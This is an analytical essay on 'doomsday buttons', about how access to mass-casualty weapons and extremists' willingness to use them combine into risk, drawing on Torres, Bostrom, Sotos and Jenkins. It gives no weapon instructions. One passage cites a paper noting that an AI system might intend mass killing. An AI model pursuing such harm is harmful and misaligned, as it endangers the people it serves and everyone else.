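# Doomsday buttons: access to mass-casualty weapons and extremists' willingness to use them

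## What a doomsday button is, and why access and willingness must be considered together

A doomsday button is an imagined device that lets one person cause mass death at will. Philosophers and security researchers use the idea to think about a practical worry. Some technologies that could kill very large numbers of people, particularly biotechnology, are becoming cheaper and easier to use, so more individuals and small groups may gain access to them. The thought experiment removes the years of work, the money and the accomplices that a real attack requires, so the outcome depends only on whether a person chooses to press the button.

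In *Who would destroy the world?*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2016) asked who would do so if the means were available. Torres complained that researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects) had studied the weapons closely and neglected the people who might use them. A weapon harms nobody until someone uses it, deliberately or by mistake. Torres calls this pairing of user and weapon the agent-tool coupling, and holds that any estimate of the danger has to cover both.

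Torres compares two worlds to show why access and willingness must be considered together. World A contains many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B contains a single such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Based on the weapons and access alone, people would prefer to live in world B, but they would prefer world A if it were full of peaceniks and world B were full of psychopaths.

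The comparison shows that motives can matter more than weapons, but not that they usually do, because Torres chose the two populations to produce that result and no real country consists of pacifists. A slightly earlier version, in *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), described the peaceable species as one whose members "almost never" resort to violence. If each member had a world-ending weapon, a single exception would be enough to end the world. A peaceful temperament also does not prevent accidents, as Torres concedes.

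### A test of motive and a model of access

Writers use the doomsday button in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to test motive, by assuming that killing is equally easy for everyone and asking what different people want. Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a doomsday button, and asks what sort of person would press one on purpose. If the button would end the species, that person must be indifferent to their own survival and want every other human dead. Most states and political terrorists meet neither condition, because they want to change the world and want themselves or their people to be there afterwards.

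Torres also applies the test to real killers, and judges that Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, would plausibly have pressed the button. This is a guess, and judgements about other people face the same difficulty, because nobody can run the test with a real button. They have to rest on what people say, or on what they did with far weaker means.

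People occasionally say they would press such a button. Pentti Linkola, a Finnish ornithologist, fisherman and radical environmentalist who wanted a much smaller human population, told a newspaper in 1994, "If there were a button I could press, I would sacrifice myself without hesitating", so long as millions of people would die. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes the remark in its account of extreme environmentalism. An ideal doomsday button would require very little of the ability and bravery that Linkola said he lacked when asked in 2007 why he had not become a terrorist.

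The button can also model access, with human nature held fixed while the number of people who can reach the device changes. The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, wrote of "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". He argued that one person's irrational act or error could then kill everybody. But Rees doubted that such a world would come about, because it might be too unstable, like a very tall house of cards. Millions of people would gain the power to commit outrages on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks long before anyone gained the power to end the world, and repeated attacks might corrode society first.

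Access also comes in degrees. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines two worlds. In the world of "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon in an afternoon. In the world of "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. He thinks the first world would certainly put civilization in danger. In the second, he thinks most cities might well survive, though a well-funded terrorist organization would become a much greater threat.

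The two uses can identify different people. Linkola met the test of motive by saying he would press the button, but he probably would not have acted if doing so had required a year's work and four partners. A conscientious virologist, by contrast, may count in a model of access but would never press the button.

### Where real weapons fall short of the button

The ideal doomsday button is certain to work, works at once, costs almost nothing, needs only one person to use it, and has a total effect. A mass-casualty option is a real way for a person or group to kill thousands of people or more. Every such option lacks at least one of these five properties, and most lack several.

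A nuclear weapon destroys its target at once, but it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Bostrom describes as very difficult and expensive to produce. He counts nine states with nuclear weapons and no known case of a non-state group that had one. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that a nuclear explosion in New York would be a catastrophe but would not threaten humanity as a whole, and they see no plausible way for terrorists to collect enough warheads of their own to pose such a threat. Even a head of state's "nuclear button" is a figure of speech for a multi-step procedure that other people have to carry out.

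Pathogens come closer to total effect because they copy themselves, and contagious ones spread without further help. But natural barriers and the human response to an outbreak make it hard for any disease to kill everyone, and experts disagree on how soon biotechnology might put such a disease within a small group's reach. An outbreak is also slow, and even the person who started it can't be sure how it will unfold. A chemical or biological attack is extremely hard to carry out at all, according to *25 Years After 9/11. The Next Global Shock Could be Infinitely Worse*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank.

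The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of willingness without access. Bergen (2026) recalls that it had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and a policy of recruiting among Japan's best and brightest. Its leader came to believe that the cult must bring on the apocalypse, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It managed a nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, which killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Bergen thinks that American officials who knew this history would have been more sceptical, after the attacks of September 2001, that al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack with such weapons. The case is good evidence that money and fervour were not enough to secure a doomsday button in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about people with today's tools.

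Cyberattacks reverse this pattern. One person may be able to afford and carry out an attack, but computer code can kill only by acting through something else, such as a hospital, a power grid or a state's weapons. In the most extreme version that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider, intruders gain control of a state's nuclear weapons; in a less extreme one, they feed a false alarm into its early-warning system and the state launches by mistake. Either way, the attacker must first break into some of the best-protected systems in the world, though experts disagree about how secure they are.

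Each missing property excludes some of the people who would have pressed an ideal button. Expense excludes the poor, and delay gives the police time to notice and the attacker time to reconsider. The need for partners may exclude the most people. Kallenborn and Ackerman reason that among some eight billion people, a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, for reasons that may make sense to nobody else. A group is harder to assemble, because its members must share that wish, and few belief systems could lead several people to it.

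### Three levels of harm

Whether someone "would press the button" depends on what the button does. Mass casualties, in the sense used above, begin at thousands of deaths. Bostrom sets the threshold for civilizational devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Extinction means that nobody, or almost nobody, is left.

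A1 catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament that counted as extinction any event that cut the human population below 5,000. The forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, imply a 0.2 per cent chance that a genetically engineered pandemic would cause extinction if it occurred. The specialists' forecasts imply a 3.9 per cent chance. These estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, which is a reason not to rely on either, but both groups' forecasts made extinction unlikely even if such a pandemic occurred.

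Extremists differ in how much destruction they want. The Irish Republican Army, as Torres remarks, needed a Northern Ireland to reclaim, so it would have had no use for a button that killed everyone there. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humans to die out. An environmental group called RISE, which Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened, so it needed a planet that could still support life. Linkola spoke of millions of deaths, which is still well short of Bostrom's threshold. Only an omnicidal agent, someone who would kill everyone if able to, wants extinction in the strict sense, and such people are a small and odd mix.

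An attacker may aim for one level of harm and cause a higher one. Torres gives the example of a state that launches what it believes is a limited number of nuclear missiles and causes a nuclear winter. Separate attacks can also add up to a higher level of harm. Bostrom argues that if any individual could destroy a city, hundreds probably would, and civilization could collapse even though none of them wanted to destroy it or could have done so alone.

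### Access, willingness and the dispute between four views

Access means being able to obtain and use a mass-casualty option from start to finish. Knowing how a weapon works or owning one part of it is not enough. A holder is anyone who has access. Willingness is the chance that an agent with access to a particular option would use it in a given period. This chance can change over time, so someone who is harmless this year may be dangerous in ten years. This report is mostly about extremists, meaning people or non-state groups whose beliefs or grievances lead them to endorse large-scale violence, but the definitions apply equally to a president or a laboratory technician.

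The risk depends on how many people have access to a doomsday button and how likely each of them is to use it. A very large number of people with access can offset a very low willingness to use it, and vice versa. Accidental use adds to the risk in the same way. Torres supposes that 500 people out of ten billion have a doomsday button and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that somebody does so within the decade is then 99 per cent, according to the survival formula, which multiplies together every holder's chance of not pressing the button.

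Simply multiplying access by willingness can mislead, however, if the people who gain access differ from those who already had it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raises this concern in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggests that the unskilled among them might gain the most if AI made it much easier to kill many people. If he is right, long training has selected most of the people who have access today, so their restraint is a poor guide to how the next million would behave.

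Few people dispute that both factors count. They disagree about which one settles the matter in practice, and their answers fall into four views.

The view that access is the deciding factor starts from the fact that people vary. Bostrom calls actors who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even at high cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual", and he thinks any large population contains some. If he is right, the outcome depends on how many people can reach the button, since a few of them will always be willing to press it.

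Those who think willingness is the deciding factor reply that the people who would press the button are fewer and stranger than the word "terrorist" suggests. Most extremists, they argue, have a cause that needs a surviving world, so a count of extremists greatly overstates the number of people who would end the world. Torres agrees about political terrorists but worries about the exceptions, whom wider access would make dangerous for the first time.

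On one view, institutions hold the real buttons, so people searching for lone fanatics are looking in the wrong place. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a military, a corporation or an AI system may intend to kill on a vast scale, as may a few individuals. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts the number of people able to end civilization with nuclear weapons at two. Neither needs to be an extremist. Bostrom's analysis also includes powerful states that would rather not destroy anything but face strong incentives to strike first.

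The remaining view is that access changes willingness, whereas the other three assume that a person's motives are set before the button appears. A weapon within reach may tempt someone who would never have looked for one, and Bostrom expects that a first attack would fix the idea in many other people's minds. Possession might instead sober people, because an attack they had only fantasized about would become something they could do to real victims. Either way, a measure of people's willingness today, when almost none of them have access, could be a very poor guide to how willing the same people would be once they had it.

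## The view that access decides: with enough buttons, someone presses one

The argument that access is the deciding factor rests on large numbers, and Bostrom makes it by imagining that physics had turned out differently.

### The "easy nukes" story

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. Building a bomb turned out to need scarce material and a huge government project. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

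Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists were bound to have the same idea. He could not have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the idea further. If he had won over Albert Einstein, as he did in real life, and they had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the ban would have put physicists out of work and left them to speculate about the reason. Some would have guessed correctly and told their friends. Spies and disgruntled employees would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it themselves.

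The government could then try to take away the ingredients, but it could not remove metal from a modern economy, and people would hide batteries and pick up broken glass. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors give up cities, glass and electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

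Bostrom's story changes one fact about physics and leaves human nature as it is. The story cannot show that such a technology exists, and he does not claim that it does. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

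### What makes a world vulnerable

The hypothesis comes with a condition. A black ball makes devastation extremely likely unless civilization has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", by which he means a world with three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
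- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states believe that their vital security is at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still qualify. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" world, building a bomb takes five people working for a year, which might not be easy enough. If the same project instead produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, only one team would have to succeed, and he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

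At the other extreme, hundreds of people could each destroy one city. Bostrom is confident that they would do so because human motives vary so widely. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity, and reasons that for any action, however wicked or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

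Bostrom offers no survey or count to support the figure. The exact number hardly matters for the destruction of cities, since a residual a tenth as large would still contain hundreds of people. It matters much more for a button that kills everyone, because many people who would destroy an enemy's city do not want to destroy their own.

The argument also depends on there being many holders. Bostrom points out that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to do it. With so few holders, the danger comes mainly from incentives that could push an ordinary leader to strike.

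### Sotos's survival model

The physician John Sotos turned this kind of reasoning into a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). The formula's inputs are E, the number of people able to end civilization, and P, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year.

The chance that one holder refrains for a year is 1 − P. If the holders act independently, the chance that all of them refrain for a year is (1 − P)^E. Over y years it is:

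survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half. Setting the formula equal to one half and taking logarithms gives y = ln(1/2) / (E ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, and ln(1/2) is about −0.7, so:

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

In one of Sotos's cases, 10,000 people hold the button (E = 10⁴) and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a year (P = 10⁻⁷). Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, which adds up to about 1 per cent in ten years. In another case, a million people hold it (E = 10⁶), but each is a hundred times less likely to use it (P = 10⁻⁹). The yearly risk is therefore the same, and the median survival time in both cases is about 700 years. If access spreads, each holder's chance of using the button has to fall in proportion to keep the risk from rising.

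The formula keeps E fixed, so it understates the risk from spreading technology. If the number of holders starts at 10,000 and doubles every ten years while P stays at one in ten million, the median falls from about 700 years to about 56. By then, nearly half a million people have the button.

Sotos estimated E from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, which lists about 180,000 people who have written five or more genetics papers. If each of them had a doomsday button and a one in ten million chance of using it in a year, civilization's median survival time would be about 39 years. At one in a hundred million, it would be about 390 years. Sotos concludes that the expected lifespan of human civilization is decades to centuries, even under optimistic assumptions about psychology.

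But publishing a paper doesn't show that someone has access. An author may have contributed statistics or patient samples and never handled a pathogen. Even an expert with the right skills would need a pathogen that could end civilization, and no one has shown that one exists. The count also misses skilled technicians who rarely publish. It is a reasonable guess at how many people might gain access if making such a pathogen became routine laboratory work, but a poor estimate of how many have access now. The result also depends heavily on this count. If only one in a hundred of those authors actually had access, 39 years would become 3,900.

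### Accidents need far fewer holders

Torres calculates a much higher risk from far fewer people. In the earlier example of 500 holders, each with a 1 per cent chance of an accident per decade, the chance that all of them avoid one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

The result comes from the accident rate. A 1 per cent chance per decade is about one in a thousand per year, which is ten thousand times the rate of deliberate use in Sotos's case of 10,000 holders. If Torres's 500 people pressed the button at Sotos's rate instead, the risk per decade would be 0.05 per cent.

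Torres chose 1 per cent as an illustration, and it is far too high for many weapons, because someone who spends a year building a bomb does so deliberately. The figure is more plausible for a pathogen that researchers make for a legitimate purpose and then fail to contain, though nearly all such escapes would fall far short of ending civilization. Even so, if careful, well-meaning people are much more likely to make a mistake than to commit mass murder, accidents could account for most of the risk from wider access.

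### Why removing half the danger may do so little

If the authorities in Torres's world took the button away from half of its 500 holders, the risk per decade would fall from 99.3 per cent to about 92 per cent. They would have to take it from all but about ten people, a cut of 98 per cent, to lower the risk to 10 per cent.

The same thing happens with deliberate use. If the holders would be expected to use the button x times over some period, the chance of at least one use is about 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. Here is what halving x does:

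| Expected uses in the period | Risk of at least one use | Risk after halving | Cut needed to reach a 10 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | none |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 89% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.5% |

Halving the number of people willing to press the button roughly halves the risk when even one use is unlikely, but when several uses are likely, it still leaves someone to press it. This fits Bostrom's view that screening could help in the early years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Employers could turn away the few applicants who seem dangerous, which would delay any attack and give others time to prepare defences.

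Delay is more valuable than it appears from the table. In Sotos's formula, halving either E or P doubles the median survival time, so 700 years becomes 1,400. Doubling that time might be enough for a society that expects to develop good vaccines or detection systems within decades.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. It might, with roughly equal likelihood, let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of willing users needed to devastate civilization could therefore be anywhere from one to more than a thousand. Halving the residual helps only if that number lies between the residual's old size and its new one.

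Bostrom does not set out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. A factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number of users required could lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, each equally likely, then halving the residual changes the outcome in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. The estimate depends heavily on that even spread. Someone with good reason to think the next dangerous technology would require about as many users as the residual contains should expect a much larger benefit from halving it.

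Sotos's formula multiplies E by P, so halving the number of holders does as much good as halving each holder's willingness. People who put access first do so because they judge that access could change by a much larger factor than willingness. A single discovery could spread a weapon from a few governments to millions of people within years. Bostrom cannot imagine shrinking the residual on a similar scale without re-engineering human nature across the world, so he looks to intensive preventive policing instead.

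### Holders who are not independent, constant or certain to succeed

Multiplying the holders' chances together is correct only if they act independently. Suppose that Torres's 500 holders work in 50 laboratories of ten people each, and that any accident in a laboratory sets off all ten of its buttons. Each button still has a 1 per cent chance of being set off per decade. But with only 50 independent chances of disaster instead of 500, the risk of at least one falls from 99 per cent to about 40 per cent.

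Imitation matters only if the first use leaves people alive to imitate it. If each use destroys one city, imitation could turn a single attack into hundreds. But governments would react to the first attack, and might shut down the laboratories or arrest likely imitators before that happened.

A constant P is harder to defend, because access itself may change willingness and people's lives change in any case. Sotos's formula also treats everyone with access as very slightly dangerous every year, so civilization is certain to end eventually, whereas Bostrom describes a few dangerous people among a harmless majority. If one person in a million is dangerous, as Bostrom's figure has it, and 180,000 people chosen at random get buttons, there is about an 84 per cent chance that none of them is dangerous. In that case, waiting longer adds no risk from deliberate use until someone changes or new people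 gain access.

The formula also counts every use as the end of civilization. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median survival time would be a hundred times longer. With Sotos's 180,000 scientists and P at one in ten million, the formula gives a median of 39 years. If each use caused extinction only as often as the tournament forecasts imply for an engineered pandemic, the median time to extinction would be about 19,000 years using the superforecasters' 0.2 per cent, or 1,000 years using the specialists' 3.9 per cent. A collapse short of extinction could come much sooner.

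### Not knowing how dangerous people are

Sotos remarks that variation in P always lowers the chance of survival. He is right if the holders differ and their average is known. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of pressing the button this year. The chance that nobody presses it is about 37 per cent. If instead one of them is certain to press it and the other 999 never would, the average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of survival is zero. Milder differences have a smaller effect. If ten people each have a 10 per cent chance and the rest have none, the chance of survival is about 35 per cent.

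But the remark is wrong when nobody knows what the average is. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that people are fairly safe, with 0.1 expected uses over the next century, or dangerous, with 9.9. The average of the two is five. Civilization has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century in the first case and almost none in the second, so its overall chance is about 45 per cent, whereas putting the average of five straight into the formula gives 0.7 per cent.

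This matters because no one has measured P, and reasonable guesses differ by several factors of ten. A calculation that uses one best guess for the average can make disaster look nearly certain when it may be likely or unlikely. Even with this uncertainty included, the chance of catastrophe in this example is still 55 per cent.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) deals with a similar problem in astronomy. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why people see no sign of other civilizations if the universe contains many. The paper shows that once scientists account properly for how little they know, it is not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. The absence of signs then needs no special explanation and gives no reason to be pessimistic about humanity's survival.

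### Doomsday buttons and silent civilizations

That result weakens one use of the access argument. Sotos suggests that advanced biotechnology might explain why we see no other civilizations, because every civilization that develops it eventually destroys itself. For this explanation to work, almost no civilization can survive. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* notes that the puzzle would remain even if 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves.

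Under Sotos's formula, a civilization's chance of survival halves with each median lifetime, so after 80 of them only about one civilization in 10²⁴ is left. Sotos links this to the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space. But the result requires every civilization to keep the same risk for all that time. A few that learned to restrict access, or whose members were unusually peaceful, would last much longer and make up most of the survivors.

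The mathematician Joshua Cooper proposed a similar explanation in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that every species capable of space travel soon works out its own genetic chemistry, then dies out when someone designs a pathogen to kill everyone. In Sotos's account of the model, a civilization lasts about 8,000 years. Yet the figures he reports imply about 1,000 releases a year, the number expected if each of ten billion people had a one in ten million chance of releasing a pathogen that year.

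These numbers are hard to reconcile with a civilization that lasts for millennia. If each release killed half of the people alive, 33 releases would reduce ten billion people to about one, and at 1,000 releases a year that would take twelve days. The numbers could be consistent if releases become rarer as the population shrinks. A population that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, so it could hold steady if one release halved it every 35 years. At an annual chance of one in ten million per person, releases would be that rare once about 290,000 people were left. For most of the 8,000 years, the population would then be the size of a modest city, so the figure would be little guide to how long a civilization of billions could last with so many willing attackers.

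### Is destruction getting easier?

All of these models show what would happen if many people gained access, but Hanson doubts that more people are in fact gaining it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he wrote that many people in the technology world believed small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs and computer hacking. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms.

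Hanson quoted two others with similar views. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, had plotted a standard index of weapon lethality and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

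Cost per death is an imperfect measure of access because, as one of Hanson's readers objected, thieves do not pay what it cost to build the weapon they steal. Theft is a possible route to access, but no non-state group is known to have stolen a nuclear weapon.

*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) traces warnings of catastrophic bioterrorism back almost to the beginning of bioethics, and examines why bioethicists repeat them when new biotechnologies emerge. Earlier false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence when someone claims that a new tool would let anyone cause mass death, but they are weaker evidence that the danger is absent. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, as in Sotos's examples, there is a 95 per cent chance that fifty years would pass without a catastrophe. And if hardly anyone had access during those years, we could infer almost nothing from the lack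 of a catastrophe about what people would do with access.

A black ball also would not have to continue an existing trend. Only twelve years passed between Szilard's walk and the first atomic bombs, and no one charting weapons in 1932 would have predicted them. Still, that leap in destructive power went to governments that could pay for enormous projects, and Hanson doubts that the next one would reach individuals. His evidence dates from 2018, so it cannot show what newer tools have made possible.

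## The view that willingness decides: most extremists need a world that survives

Bostrom's argument requires only that a few people in a very large population be willing to use a mass-casualty weapon, whoever they are. On the view that willingness decides, it matters who those people could be. Extremists kill for a purpose, and a button that killed everyone would defeat almost every purpose for which people have taken up terrorism.

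### What most extremists need afterwards

Separatists want a territory and a people to live in it. Revolutionaries want to free a class or a nation, and usually expect to govern it. Even suicide bombers, who accept their own deaths, die for a group that they want to survive. Extortionists, whom Bostrom lists among the people who might destroy a city, could threaten to press a doomsday button, but if they pressed it, nobody would be left to pay them.

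Religious extremists often need survivors too. Al-Qaeda wants Islamic law to govern the whole world, according to Torres, and that requires people to live under it. Several white supremacist groups influenced by Christian Identity, a racist reading of Christianity, call for a "racial holy war". They hope for an Aryan victory that puts white men back in charge, according to a description quoted in Gregg's *Religious Terrorism* (2020). Such people might welcome a weapon that killed billions of others, but not one that also killed the victors.

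This argument requires only that extremists avoid doing something that would obviously wreck their goals. They don't have to be decent, or even sensible about those goals.

### Jenkins's dictum and its revision

Terrorists also need an audience. Brian Jenkins, an analyst at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 1975 that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The journalist Judith Miller recalls in *Catastrophe Update* that the well-known groups of the time, such as the IRA, the Basque separatists of ETA and Italy's Red Brigades, had not killed in large numbers.

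Jenkins was thinking about nuclear weapons. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), his testimony to a committee of the California State Assembly, he argued that the attraction of nuclear terrorism lay mostly in the word "nuclear". Almost any act linked to the word would produce fear and publicity, so even a hoax might work. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), he added that mass casualties could turn the population against the terrorists, and he ranked the detonation of a nuclear bomb among the least likely threats. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he still thought killing large numbers of people would not serve the purposes of most terrorist groups.

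Almost twenty years after the dictum, Bruce Hoffman, who had worked under Jenkins at RAND, challenged it. Jenkins later revised it himself. In *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), he wrote that the worst attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. He had attributed the earlier restraint to terrorists' sense of morality and to their worries about splitting the group, losing supporters and provoking a crackdown. Long, brutal conflicts had weakened that restraint, he argued. The more squeamish members left, attacks became so common that it took more deaths to make headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political agendas. He now thought many terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead".

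After the revision, the dictum offers little reassurance about weapons that could kill thousands or even millions, because Jenkins judged that jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary. But he did not withdraw the point that terrorists want people watching, and a group that wants an audience cannot want everyone dead. The dictum is therefore still a fairly good guide to whether terrorists would try to end the world, though a poor one to whether they would use a nuclear bomb.

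Jenkins found that extremists still had limits after 2001. Even the most fanatical jihadists argued among themselves about how many Muslim deaths were acceptable and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good.

He also thought a change in method had led analysts to neglect the terrorists themselves. Analysts used to study an enemy's intentions and capabilities, but after 2001 they increasingly began with a weak point, such as a bridge or a reactor, and imagined an attacker and a worst case. Such a scenario tends to go from seeming possible to seeming probable, then inevitable and imminent, without anyone learning more about a real group. When analysts instead play the part of terrorists and plan an operation, many of the imagined attacks look unattractive or too difficult.

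### Who might still press it

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three belief systems that could lead a group to want humanity or civilization to end. Historically, the most common is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, which they call cathartic utopianism. They find versions of it in the extreme fringes of most major religions, in new religious movements and in groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive the cataclysm, while others accept that everyone will die physically but trust that something immortal will remain. Most of these believers wait for God or some other power to act, but the dangerous ones think they must start the cataclysm themselves.

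Torres found groups that wanted the world destroyed and groups that killed themselves, but no notable group that combined the two. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed themselves and no one else in March 1997, believing that a spacecraft behind the Hale-Bopp comet would collect them. Torres thinks a group that wants to do both could still emerge, because the necessary ideas already exist in many traditions.

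Extreme environmentalists reason from the harm that people do to other species. In a thought experiment by Torres, scientists trace a mass extinction to a species of cockroach, and people exterminate it. A radical who gives human beings no special worth may conclude that they should be exterminated too. The Gaia Liberation Front, in a manifesto quoted by Kallenborn and Ackerman, calls humankind an "alien species" and a "virus". But someone who thinks that all creatures have equal worth has a reason not to kill human beings, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children, rejects violence and coercion.

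The environmentalist James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010, demanding that the channel broadcast programmes against human reproduction. Police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone. That seems plausible, though Lee's demand for programmes suggests that he still hoped to persuade people.

Individuals can also come to want to kill everyone without any shared ideology. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention people whose depression or trauma turns into hatred of humanity, and people whose delusions include an instruction to end the world. Torres thinks this group of loners may be the largest of all. Torres's main example is the Columbine killers, whose propane bombs failed to explode but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. One of them, Eric Harris, wrote in his journal about wanting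 to kill mankind.

Even here the need for an audience may matter. Harris and Klebold wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and if their deeper motive was revenge on bullies, as Torres believes, they wanted to show people who was in charge. A button that ended the species would leave nobody to impress. Torres thinks the scale of the act would be a reason to press it, because it would be the biggest exit possible. The lack of survivors could equally be a reason not to, and the evidence from Columbine doesn't show which would have mattered more to them.

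People who are angry at the world don't always want to kill. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over zoning, armoured a bulldozer and demolished several buildings in his town. Some residents believed he had taken care not to injure anyone, and he was the only person to die. Torres uses him as a model of someone who might try to wreck civilization without wanting to kill its people.

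### The benevolent world-exploder

The third belief system in Kallenborn and Ackerman's list comes from moral philosophy. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best balance of happiness over suffering. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and in the strong version of their view, only suffering counts.

The philosopher R. N. Smart attacked the idea in a short paper in the journal *Mind* in 1958. He was responding to Karl Popper, who had suggested that governments should aim to reduce misery and leave people to pursue happiness for themselves. Smart imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. If only suffering counts, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler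 the benevolent world-exploder. He thought the act plainly wicked and concluded that a theory that required it must be false.

Philosophers have answered him in several ways. The simplest is a weaker version of the theory, in which happiness counts, but less than suffering. Happiness could then outweigh suffering if the future were good enough. Another reply is to limit what anyone may do to reduce suffering. Popper offered his suggestion alongside other principles, such as tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and a ruler who kills everybody without asking violates both. Some negative utilitarians want to minimize frustrated preferences instead of painful experiences. Most people want to go on living, so killing them frustrates one of their strongest preferences, even if they feel nothing.

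Simon Knutsson argues in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that ordinary utilitarianism faces a similar objection, because it too could require someone to kill everyone if happier beings would take their place. If the objection counts against both theories, it gives no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism. This is a fair answer to utilitarians who use Smart's argument, but it doesn't make the world-exploder's act any more defensible, and someone who rejects both theories can fully accept it.

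Smart's weapon is also an ideal doomsday button that no real weapon resembles. A lethal pandemic would cause terrible suffering, and if it failed to kill everyone, the survivors and their descendants would have worse lives than before. A strong negative utilitarian who thought carefully about the odds would therefore have a good reason not to try. But that reason would weaken if they became convinced that the weapon would kill everyone.

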